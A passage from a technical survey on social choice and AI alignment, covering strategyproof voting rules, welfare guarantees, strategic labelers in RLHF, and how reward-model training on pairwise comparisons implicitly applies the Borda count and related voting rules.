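*Quadratic voting* is a simpler payment scheme in which people pay v² to buy v votes for or against a proposal. One more vote costs about 2v. Suppose every vote has the same small chance p of deciding the outcome. Someone who values the outcome at u will buy votes until 2v = pu, which gives v = pu/2. Each person's votes are then proportional to their stake, so the side with more to gain in total wins.

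The main evidence for this is theoretical. Drexl and Kleiner cite a 2016 result by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, who showed that their mechanism nearly maximises welfare in equilibrium, where everyone responds optimally to correct beliefs about the others. It isn't strategyproof, though, because someone who expects a close vote should buy more votes than someone who cares just as much but thinks the result is settled. If people pay in money, the votes also measure willingness to pay, as under VCG.

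### What remains possible without payments

Most voting takes place without payments. In this setting, Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved what is now called the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*. It states that if a deterministic strategyproof rule can elect at least three different alternatives, it is a dictatorship, which means that one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Voters can therefore manipulate plurality, the Borda count and Plurality Veto. The theorem holds even if voters report utilities instead of rankings.

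Lotteries allow more. In 1977 Gibbard described every strategyproof lottery that uses only rankings, assuming that voters are never indifferent and maximise expected utility. Each one amounts to drawing a rule at random from a fixed set, without looking at the ballots. Every rule in the set is itself strategyproof and has one of two forms:

- It depends on the ballot of one fixed voter. It need not be a dictatorship, because it could toss a coin between this voter's top two alternatives.
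- It can elect only two fixed alternatives, for example by a majority vote between them.

Randomised scoring rules, which pick alternatives in proportion to their points, fit this description. Picking in proportion to points is the same as drawing a random voter and then picking that voter's k-th choice with probability aₖ, the share of a voter's points that goes to k-th place. A voter's ballot matters only if the rule draws that voter, and all it does then is decide which alternative gets which of these probabilities. Suppose a voter prefers x to y but puts y in k-th place and x lower down, in l-th place. Swapping them back changes the voter's expected utility, if drawn, by

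(aₖ − aₗ) · (u(x) − u(y))

This is never negative as long as higher places never get fewer points.

This protection is lost if the alternative with the most points always wins. In the earlier example with eleven voters, B won the Borda count by 15 to 14. If two A supporters had moved B from second place to last, A would have won.

Requiring a rule to be strategyproof reduces the total utility it can guarantee in the worst case on the unit-sum scale by very little. According to Ebadian and colleagues, the best randomised scoring rules, which are strategyproof, come within a factor of order √(log m) of the limit for all rules.

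### Welfare guarantees for strategyproof rules

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use the unit-range scale, where the loss of welfare is greater. They measure a rule by the fraction of the maximum possible welfare that it guarantees (1 divided by its distortion). Their rule picks uniformly at random from all m alternatives with probability 3/4. Otherwise, it draws a random voter and picks uniformly from that voter's top ⌊√m⌋ alternatives. They prove that the guaranteed fraction is at least 0.37·m^(−3/4). With 100 alternatives this is about 1.2%, barely above the 1% that a uniform pick guarantees. With 10,000 alternatives it is 0.037%, compared with 0.01%.

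They also prove that with m ≥ 20 alternatives and enough voters, no strategyproof lottery based on rankings can guarantee more than 5·m^(−2/3) of the maximum total utility. One example of their construction has 1,001 alternatives, including one called X. Each of 1,000 voters cares almost only about one alternative, which is different for each voter and is never X. Another 100 voters each give a utility of nearly 1 to a separate set of ten alternatives, and only slightly less to X. The total utility of X is then close to 100, while no other alternative has much more than 2.

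A rule that uses one random ballot selects a ballot from one of the 100 voters about 9% of the time. It can pick X from that ballot with a probability of at most 1/11, because ten alternatives are ranked above X. If the rule gave X a higher probability than one of those ten, the voter could gain by swapping the two on the ballot. A majority vote between two random alternatives includes X only 0.2% of the time. Any mixture of such rules therefore elects X less than 1% of the time, and expected welfare is at most about 3% of the maximum.

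In a follow-up manuscript, Lee states a guarantee of order m^(−2/3), which matches this limit. The stable lottery rule guarantees 1/(2√m) on the same scale, so it can't be strategyproof. The two rates differ by a factor of order m^(1/6), which is only 10 with a million alternatives.

Strategyproof rules that use utilities may do better, but nobody has a full description of them. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen do show that none can guarantee 94% with three or more voters and alternatives. Their proof uses the three voters from the start of this section:

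1. A has a welfare of 2.3 and the next best alternative has 2. To reach 94% of 2.3, which is 2.162, a rule must pick A at least 54% of the time. Voter 1's expected utility is then at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.838.
2. Now suppose voter 1's utility for A is really about 0. The totals are 1.6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. To reach 94% of 2, the rule's probabilities must satisfy 1.6a + 2b + c ≥ 1.88.
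3. The original voter 1 could pretend to have these utilities, and would then get 0.7a + b. If the rule is strategyproof, this can't exceed 0.838.
4. Subtracting gives 0.9a + b + c ≥ 1.042, which is impossible because the three probabilities add up to 1.

One rule that does use utilities is the *quadratic lottery* of Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz. It draws a random voter, whose utilities for three alternatives are 1, α and 0, and picks

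- the first choice with probability (4 − α²)/6
- the second choice with probability (1 + 2α)/6
- the last choice with probability (1 − α)²/6

A voter who reports a instead of α has an expected utility of (4 − a² + α(1 + 2a))/6, which is greatest when a = α. To raise the chance of their second choice, the voter must give up some chance of their first, just as voters in quadratic voting give up money for votes.

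For three alternatives and large electorates, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give these guarantees:

| Strategyproof rule | Share of the greatest welfare |
|---|---|
| Random alternative | 33% |
| Random voter's favourite | 50% |
| Majority vote between two random alternatives | 50% |
| Best rule that uses one random voter's ranking | 61% |
| Best rule that uses everyone's rankings | between 61.6% and 64.1% |
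| Best rule that uses one random voter's utilities | more than 66% |

The rule in the fourth row picks a random voter's favourite about 49% of the time and otherwise picks one of a random voter's top two with equal probability. Asking one person how much they like their second choice therefore guarantees more total utility than asking everybody for a ranking.

### Two alternatives

With two alternatives, a designer who knows the distribution of people's utilities can often find the strategyproof rule with the highest expected welfare. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, explain why the strength of a voter's preference can't affect their influence under such a rule. Everyone who favours a reform wants to make it as likely as possible, so if reporting strong support raised its chances, every supporter would report strong support.

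The rule can still use what the designer knows in advance. If everyone's utilities come from the same distribution, independently, the best rule is a vote with a suitable threshold. Suppose supporters gain U⁺ on average from the reform and opponents lose U⁻ on average. With k supporters among n voters, the rule should adopt the reform when

k·U⁺ > (n − k)·U⁻

If opponents lose twice as much as supporters gain, the reform needs more than two thirds of the votes. Many constitutions require this kind of majority for amendments.

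The best rule gives more votes to people whom the designer expects to have more at stake. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, prove that each person's weight should equal their expected gain from getting the alternative they prefer. In the five-voter example, the choice between A and B is worth 0.05 to each A supporter and 0.80 to each B supporter. If the designer knew beforehand that these were the typical stakes for these people, each A supporter would get a weight of 1 and each B supporter a weight of 16, and B would win by 32 to 3. If the designer had the same expectations about all five, the weights would be equal and A would win.

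Unequal weights violate the principle of one person, one vote. In *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, Azrieli defines the loss from keeping that principle as the fraction of expected welfare that a group gives up by treating everyone's vote alike.

Azrieli, Jain and Kim found a way to avoid some of this loss. Suppose a reform is equally likely to help or hurt each of three voters. Two of them each gain 10 or lose 100, and the third gains or loses 1. The best rule that only counts votes requires unanimity, because any opponent is likely to be one who loses 100. Its expected welfare is 21/8, or about 2.6. If voters instead report their gains or losses, and the reform also passes when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, expected welfare rises to 5. This rule still ignores who submitted each report. To stop voters from gaining by lying, it also adopts the reform after two combinations of reports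 that honest voters never submit. The third voter then faces a 25% chance of reform whatever they report.

This rule depends on everyone knowing the exact distribution of values, and honesty is best only on average. If honesty had to be best whatever the others report, rules that use numbers would be impossible. With only two voters, such rules provably never beat a vote.

Kim shows that with three or more alternatives, rules of this weaker kind can use strength of preference to achieve more welfare than any ranking-based rule. The welfare lost by keeping people honest may be small in practice. Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl simulated two people with opposite favourites and a possible compromise, and found that the best rule that kept them honest often lost little welfare.

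### Alternatives along a line

Some sets of three or more alternatives have a natural order, such as low, medium and high budgets. If each voter has a favourite and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies. Picking the median of the voters' favourites is then strategyproof. A voter who wants a higher budget than the median can change the result only by reporting a favourite below the median, which moves the result further from what they want.

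The median doesn't depend on how far away the other voters are, so it may not maximise total utility. In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed how to adjust it by adding n − 1 "phantom" ballots to the n real ones and taking the median of all 2n − 1. The phantoms are fixed, so the rule remains strategyproof. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) works out where a utilitarian should put the phantoms.

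In their simplest case, each voter has a type between 0 and 1, and utility for each alternative changes linearly with the type. Let x be the type that is indifferent between two neighbouring alternatives. Let c be the average type below x and C the average type above it. Then the number of phantom ballots on the lower side should be

n · (x − c)/(C − c)

rounded down. If types are uniform, c = x/2 and C = (1 + x)/2, so the formula simplifies to nx, and each alternative gets phantoms roughly in proportion to how many people are likely to favour it.

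Suppose there are five voters, and types below 0.25 favour a low budget, those between 0.25 and 0.75 a medium one, and the rest a high one. Of the four phantom ballots, one is for low, two are for medium and one is for high. If three voters want a low budget and two want a high one, the ordinary median is low. Adding the phantoms gives four ballots for low, two for medium and three for high, so the median becomes medium. This is the better choice on average because, with linear utilities, the group's welfare is greatest at the alternative that the average type prefers. The three low types average 0.125 and the two high types 0.875, so the average of all five is 0.425, which is in the medium range.

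Under independence and regularity conditions, the rule approaches the greatest possible welfare as the number of voters grows. Gershkov and colleagues mention taxation as an application. Average income is typically above the median, so a majority may choose higher taxes than would maximise total utility in their model. Adding phantom ballots for lower taxes would correct this. That conclusion assumes a dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, which many utilitarians would deny.

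### Annotators who shade their labels

People who compare answers to train an AI model, called labelers, can also try to influence the result by choosing as if they had different preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. It assumes that each labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. The developer estimates the weights from the labeler's comparisons and trains the model to maximise average reward.

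In one example, reply a scores ½ on each of two features, and reply b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, and labeler 2 only about the second. Reply a has a total reward of 1 and b has ¾, so the model chooses a if both labelers are honest. If labeler 1 answers as though the second feature were bad, with weights of 1 and −1, the estimated totals become ½ for a and ¾ for b. The model then chooses b, which raises labeler 1's reward from ½ to ¾ and lowers labeler 2's from ½ to 0. A similar example shows that training for the worst-off labeler does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

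The damage can be much greater, as in another example where a single labeler claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody, including that labeler, cares about. The welfare of the model's choice then falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. This can happen only if the method lets one labeler report preferences as strong as everyone else's combined, so capping each person's influence would limit the harm.

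Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the greatest possible welfare, however much data it has. They derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but a direct argument also covers methods that choose at random. Suppose each labeler values a different reply, values it only slightly, and doesn't value any other. The method must pick at least one of these replies with probability 1/k or less. Now suppose that reply's supporter values it a thousand times as much. The probability can't rise, because the supporter could then have gained by exaggerating in the first case. So the method still picks this reply at most 1/k of the time, although nearly all the welfare now depends on it.

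Picking a random labeler's favourite reply achieves this fraction if rewards are never negative. The limit for lotteries is this severe because the rewards have no common scale. With three replies and rewards on the unit-range scale, the strategyproof lotteries above guarantee 61% of the maximum total reward for any number of labelers.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm has three steps:

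1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median of the labelers' weights for each feature.
3. Choose the model that does best if the true weights are the least favourable ones within the margins of error.

With perfect estimates, this is a separate majority vote on whether to raise or lower each feature, and it is strategyproof. If each labeler makes n comparisons and there are d features, a labeler can gain at most order √(d/n) by lying, times a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. With k labelers, the average reward falls short of the best possible by order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring logarithms and a similar coverage factor.

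The first term treats the median weight as close to the average weight in a large group. This is reasonable if weights are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority feels strongly. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it +1, the median is −0.1 and the average is +0.34. The algorithm would suppress this feature even though it increases total reward, however many labelers there were. Like a majority vote, it protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel.

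Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave estimation aside and ask which ways of combining known linear preferences are strategyproof. They show that every strategyproof method in effect offers each person a menu of possible model behaviours, which depends only on what the other people report, and gives them their favourite item on it. Two such methods are holding a separate vote on each question the model will face and aligning the model with a randomly drawn person. A single model that randomises its answers can give everyone the same expected welfare as the random draw.

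Voting on each question separately can miss large gains from compromise. Suppose three people vote on how a model should answer three questions, and on each question a different person would gain 10 from "yes" while the other two would lose 1 each. Majority voting produces three noes and no gain for anyone, while three yeses would leave each person better off by 8. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many decisions can recover such gains, even without money, and that the loss disappears as the number of decisions grows. Linking limits how often people can claim to care strongly, so they have to reveal what matters most to them.

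### Payments for influence over a model

Several papers from 2024 bring back payments, often in the style of VCG. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, by Sun and colleagues, and work by Soumalias and colleagues on combining advertisers' preferences in a language model's output. A small example shows how VCG would apply when three firms want to share one model and a developer can train it in two ways. The values are in thousands of dollars:

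| | Model P | Model Q | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Firm 2 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Firm 3 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 120 | 20 |

The developer trains Q. Without firm 2, it would have trained P, which is worth 90 to the other two firms, while Q is worth 80 to them. Firm 2 therefore pays the difference of 10, and firm 3 pays 10 for the same reason. Firm 1 could get P by claiming to value it at 95. It would gain 30 from the switch but pay 40, the amount that the other two firms would lose.

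Computing the payments is harder with real models. The developer has to find the best model for all the firms together and for every group that leaves one firm out, which can mean four optimisations for three firms. The proof that honesty is best also requires the developer to find the exact maximum each time. Training only approximates it, so a firm might gain by submitting a reward function that steers training towards a better result for itself.

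Payments make more sense for firms or advertisers than for annotators, who normally expect a developer to pay them. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes often impractical for annotators' feedback. In another 2024 paper, Hao and Duan instead collect feedback over many rounds and give more weight to annotators who prove accurate. This method suits questions with a correct answer better than matters of taste, where an annotator in the minority may be honest.

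## What voting rule does training a language model on human comparisons apply?

Training one language model on the labelers' comparisons combines their conflicting judgements into a single way of answering. The standard method does this by applying a voting rule, with the labelers as voters, although the developer usually hasn't chosen one. Under idealised conditions the rule is the Borda count, but practical details of training can change it.

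### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from a model that already writes fluent answers, called the reference model, and changes those probabilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure:

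1. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one.
2. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a *reward function*, typically a neural network, which gives each answer a single number r.
3. The developer trains the language model to give answers with high rewards while staying close to the reference model.

The second step uses the *Bradley–Terry model* of choice. In this model, someone with utility function u prefers x to y with probability

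σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The sharpness β determines how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost never choose the answer they value less. Suppose β is 5 and the voters from the five-voter example compare A with B. An A supporter, who values A only 0.05 more than B, picks A 56% of the time. A B supporter, who values B 0.80 more than A, picks B 98% of the time.

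RLHF fits this model as though one person had made all the comparisons. It finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, taking σ(r(x) − r(y)) as the chance that x beats y. If all annotators had the same utilities and chose this way, enough data would give rewards equal to β times those utilities, plus a constant, so the answer with the highest utility would get the highest reward.

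In the third step, the developer looks for the probabilities π that maximise

average reward − λ · KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far π has moved from the reference probabilities π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π. (Some theoretical work sets a fixed limit on the divergence instead of a penalty.) Staying close is a precaution, since the fitted rewards may be badly wrong about answers unlike those the annotators saw. If the model can produce any probabilities, the best ones are proportional to

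π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not fit a separate reward function. Solving the last formula for the reward gives r(y) = λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The developer substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that DPO is equivalent to RLHF when the model can represent any probability distribution, so it applies the same voting rule.

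### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Take one prompt with m answers. Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often, the data are unlimited, and each answer's reward can be any number. Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins. The fitted rewards minimise

L = −Σ p(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The derivative of L with respect to r(x) is

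Σ [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y)]

summed over x's competitors y. Each bracket is the predicted chance that x wins minus its actual share of wins. Training therefore raises the reward of an answer that wins more often than predicted and lowers the reward of one that wins less often. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual share.

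That actual share is the chance that x beats a randomly drawn competitor, which is x's *Borda score*. If n annotators rank all m answers, the score is the Borda count divided by n(m−1). In the five-voter example, it is 80% for A, 70% for B and 0% for C.

It remains to show that a higher score means a higher reward. Imagine a new answer with reward t, and let f(t) be the sum of its predicted chances against each of the m existing answers. This sum increases with t. The condition at the minimum means that

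f(r(x)) = (m−1) · Borda(x) + ½

where the ½ is x's chance against a copy of itself. Since f is the same function for every answer, the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the condition at the minimum to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to calculate tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda voting in 2009, in nearly the form above. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to RLHF with annotators who disagree. They also covered answers that never win, like C in the five-voter example. The fitted reward of such an answer would fall without limit, but a small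 penalty on large rewards prevents this and leaves the Borda ranking intact.

### A population with hidden differences

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but that the reward function doesn't receive as input, such as who the annotator is. In their example, three groups of annotators compare answers a, b and c and always choose the one they value more:

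| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Fitted reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

Answer a has more than twice the average utility of b and beats each of the others 60% of the time. Yet b gets the highest reward, because it beats c 90% of the time. The fitted rewards predict that a beats b 46% of the time and c 74% of the time, instead of 60% for each, and that b beats c 76% of the time instead of 90%. These errors cancel out, so each answer's average predicted win rate still equals its Borda score.

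Like rankings, these comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. If the first group valued a at 3.1 instead of 10, its choices would be the same, but b would have the highest average utility.

How much the mistake matters depends on the penalty λ. If the reference model gives each answer the same probability, average utility starts at 3.6. With λ = 1, training shifts probability away from c and raises the average to about 4.0. With λ = 0.1, the model picks b 81% of the time and the average falls to 3.4. With no penalty, it always picks b and the average is 2.8. Moderate training helps because the rewards are right about c, but stronger training magnifies the small error in the order of a and b.

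Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild condition on that distribution. This assumption is plausible when the deviations are careless mistakes, but it fails when some answers divide people more than others, as answer a does. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and mention the classic criticism that it favours bland ones.

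In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for the few who need the money.

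Hidden context can also be the standard that annotators apply. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some annotators judged the helpfulness of answers and others their harmlessness. The kind of prompt largely revealed which standard applied, so they relabelled a random half of the data to bring out the conflict. They then tested reward functions on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A function trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both.

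They also trained functions that predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range lowered the figure from 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Ranking this way penalises any answer that the two standards rate very differently, so it would also count against answer a.

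### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers collect several judgements of the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every p(x, y) is then 1 or 0, apart from ties, and x's Borda score becomes the share of competitors that x beats in a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that ranking answers by this share is Copeland's rule. In the three-group population, a beats both of the others, so keeping only the majority's choice changes the winner from b to a.

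The change raises average utility here, but it wouldn't help the students who need Pell Grants, because both rules follow the majority when there are only two answers.

A developer who wants a different rule may not have the right data for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that can be applied using only the share of comparisons each answer wins against each other answer. Suppose one annotator ranks b, a, c and another ranks c, a, b. Every pair is tied at one vote each. Every pair is also tied if the rankings are a, b, c and c, b, a, but a now has a first place and b has none. The harmonic rule and plurality treat the two cases differently, so neither can be applied using only these shares. Copeland's rule, the Kemeny rule and maximal lotteries, which are not scoring rules, can be applied this way.

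### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scores also depend on which competitors an answer faces. Suppose the three-group population also compares two paraphrases of b, and annotators split evenly between any two versions of b. Answer a still beats every competitor 60% of the time. Each version of b now faces two others that it beats only half the time, so its score is 57.5% instead of 65%, and a gets the highest reward. Adding one paraphrase of c instead would raise b's score to 73%.

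Language models often produce many wordings of the same answer, and the number of wordings in the data has little to do with what people want. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the mix of answers stays the same.

Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed a correction in 2025, which Halpern and colleagues summarise. The correction represents answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. Each answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. The three versions of b then share the weight that b had alone, and the original ranking returns.

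They prove that with these weights, adding a near-copy barely changes the other rewards, provided similar answers have similar chances of winning. The developer still has to decide what counts as similar. If the developer's measure treats two answers as similar because they differ only by the word "not", the guarantee doesn't apply.

### When one function scores every answer

So far we have assumed that each answer's reward can be adjusted independently. In practice a single function scores all answers to all prompts, so changing one reward changes others. The function can therefore score answers that nobody has compared, but its ranking may no longer match the Borda count. It can even violate *unanimity*, the requirement that if every annotator prefers x to y, x gets the higher reward.

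Luise Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for *linear* rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simpler example that explains why. With numbers filled in, a single annotator gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's utility | Fitted reward |
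|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The only constraint on the fitted weights is that their squares add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the other answers mainly in the first feature. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on that feature and ranks c below b, even though the annotator prefers c to b.

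Real training may not limit the weights explicitly. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement among annotators has a similar effect, because large reward differences increase the training loss when annotators disagree about which answer is better. The limited weight then goes to the features that matter in the most frequent comparisons or differ most between answers.

Unanimity can fail even with more flexible functions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, with just three annotators and two features. Their construction for degree 2 needs only eight answers. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, with suitable limits on the weights. A developer could fit any particular set of answers with a polynomial of high enough degree, but for every degree there is a larger set of answers for which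 unanimity can fail.

With hundreds of annotators, few comparisons are likely to be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, as in methods that judge answers by a constitution. In that case, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could get the higher reward. They find that, under further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often and by the same distance. Real data won't look like this, but the result suggests that choosing or reweighting comparisons could help.

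Giving the reward function more features can expose cycles in the comparisons that no rewards can fit, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). In the paper's example, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each two thirds of the time. If the features can't distinguish x from z, these two must get the same reward, and the function wrongly predicts a tie between them. If the features distinguish all three, no rewards fit, because each result would require a reward difference of log 2, but the differences around a cycle always add to zero.

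Dong and colleagues split the avoidable part of the training loss into two terms, one for differences that the features miss and one for preferences that no single reward can represent. Under mild conditions, their lower bound on the first term falls as the features become richer, while their lower bound on the second rises. In the example, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward with or without richer features, so adding them only moves the loss from the first term to the second.

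In their experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring function, extra features could never make the best fit worse, since the function would not have to use them. The increase in the total beyond that number must therefore come from some limit on the data, the function or the training.

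### Choosing the rule through the loss function

If the loss function determines the voting rule, a developer can try to change the rule by changing the loss. The Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison keeps growing as the rewards disagree more strongly with the annotator's choice. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, instead use

σ(−(r(x) − r(y))/τ)

for a comparison that x won. When τ is small, this is close to 0 if x has the higher reward and close to 1 if y does, so the total loss nearly equals the number of comparisons that the rewards get wrong. The Kemeny rule minimises the same number. An and colleagues prove that as τ approaches zero, the fitted rewards approach the best Kemeny ranking that the reward function can represent. In the three-group population this is a, b, c.

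They propose a second loss for Copeland's rule, but the argument for it is weaker. They prove that it favours the majority's choice for a single pair, as does the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Without smoothing and the penalty on large differences, this second loss also just counts misordered comparisons, so it should lead to the Kemeny ranking too. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules choose the same answer whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so only tests without one can distinguish them.

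An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences over 5, 7 and 9 options, with a separate reward for each option. In simulations with hidden context, the Bradley–Terry loss often missed the Condorcet winner, while the Kemeny loss always found it. The Copeland loss usually found the Copeland winner when majorities were clear but was unreliable in near-ties. They did not train a language model. A loss that hardly distinguishes bad mistakes from much worse ones may be harder to optimise in that setting.

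*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with linear programs that include the desired properties as constraints. Any solution to the first program respects unanimity and follows the majority ranking whenever majority votes contain no cycle. The second program also guarantees that a Condorcet winner is ranked first. These guarantees are about majorities, so they don't ensure high average utility.

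### Following a randomly drawn annotator

The Borda count predicts which answer gets the highest reward, but a model need not always choose that answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two options with the probabilities that the fitted rewards predict. Assuming that people's utilities and the rewards are linear in the same features, and that the model faces the same mix of questions as the annotators did, they prove that everyone's expected welfare is the same as if the model had followed a randomly drawn annotator on each question.

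The proof uses the same derivative as the Borda result. At the minimum, the options the model chooses have the same average features as those the annotators chose. Since utilities are linear in the features, each person's average utility is also the same under both sets of choices. In the three-group population, with each pair equally likely, choosing according to the model's predicted probabilities gives an average utility of 3.95, the same as following a random annotator. Always choosing the option with the higher reward gives 3.87, and always choosing the one with the higher average utility gives 4.93.

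Wojtowicz and colleagues also examined human choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, language model answers and trolley problems. The language model data came from 2,387 annotators, and the researchers described the answers using 15 features. Pooled RLHF, following a random annotator and even maximising total utility each left some of these annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

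A developer can rule this out by maximising total utility subject to a minimum welfare for each person. Raising the minimum lowered the group's average welfare, and most of this loss came from protecting a small number of annotators.

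## How much average utility does training on comparisons lose when people disagree?

In the three-group population of the previous section, the answer with the highest fitted reward had less than half the average utility of the best answer. The loss could have been arbitrarily large, because those annotators always chose the answer they valued more, regardless of how much more they valued it. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that people's choices are noisy, and prove that the loss then has a limit.

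In their model, each person's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1, as it does on both the unit-sum and unit-range scales. People choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, each with their own utility function but all with the same sharpness β. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility of the model the method trains, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. Suppose first that there is no limit on how far training can move the model from the reference model.

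### What noisy choices reveal

In the five-voter example at β = 5, the three A supporters pick A over B 56% of the time, and the two B supporters pick B 98% of the time. B therefore wins 66% of comparisons, although most voters prefer A. Voters with a weak preference often pick the option they like less, so their choices partly cancel out.

In 2011, Caragiannis and Procaccia described a case in which noise in people's votes reveals total utility. If each person votes for an alternative with probability equal to their utility for it, the expected number of votes for each alternative equals its total utility. A large electorate then elects the alternative with the highest total utility.

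Comparisons would work equally well if the chance of picking x rose linearly with the utility difference, but the logistic curve flattens as the difference grows. At β = 5, someone who values x 0.1 more than y picks it 62% of the time, and someone who values it 1 more picks it 99.3% of the time. The second person cares ten times as much, but their chance of picking x is only four times as far above 50%. Halpern and colleagues point out that for any nonlinear curve, two populations can produce the same win rates but differ in average utility.

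### A population that hides its best answer

Gölz and colleagues use the flattening to show that some loss is unavoidable. With numbers filled in for β = 5, their population looks like this:

| | Answer a | Every other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% of people | 1 | 0 |
| 80.1% of people | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.199 | 0.080 |

The first group picks answer *a* over any other answer 99.3% of the time, and the second group picks it 37.8% of the time. Overall, *a* wins half of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent among the other answers, so each of those also wins half of its comparisons with the rest.

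If each person makes only one comparison, the data are just a series of fair coin tosses, and they would look the same if any other answer had been the special one. With 100 answers, every method must give at least one of them a probability of 1% or less. If that answer is the special one, average utility is at most 0.081, and the method loses a factor of 2.45. With more answers, and a majority that cares even less, the factor approaches

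C = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.53 at β = 5. No method can guarantee a smaller loss from one comparison per person. Several comparisons from the same person could reveal more, but the limit still applies to any rule that gives an option a probability of at most 1/m when it loses every majority vote. RLHF and NLHF, the alternative method described below, both belong to this class.

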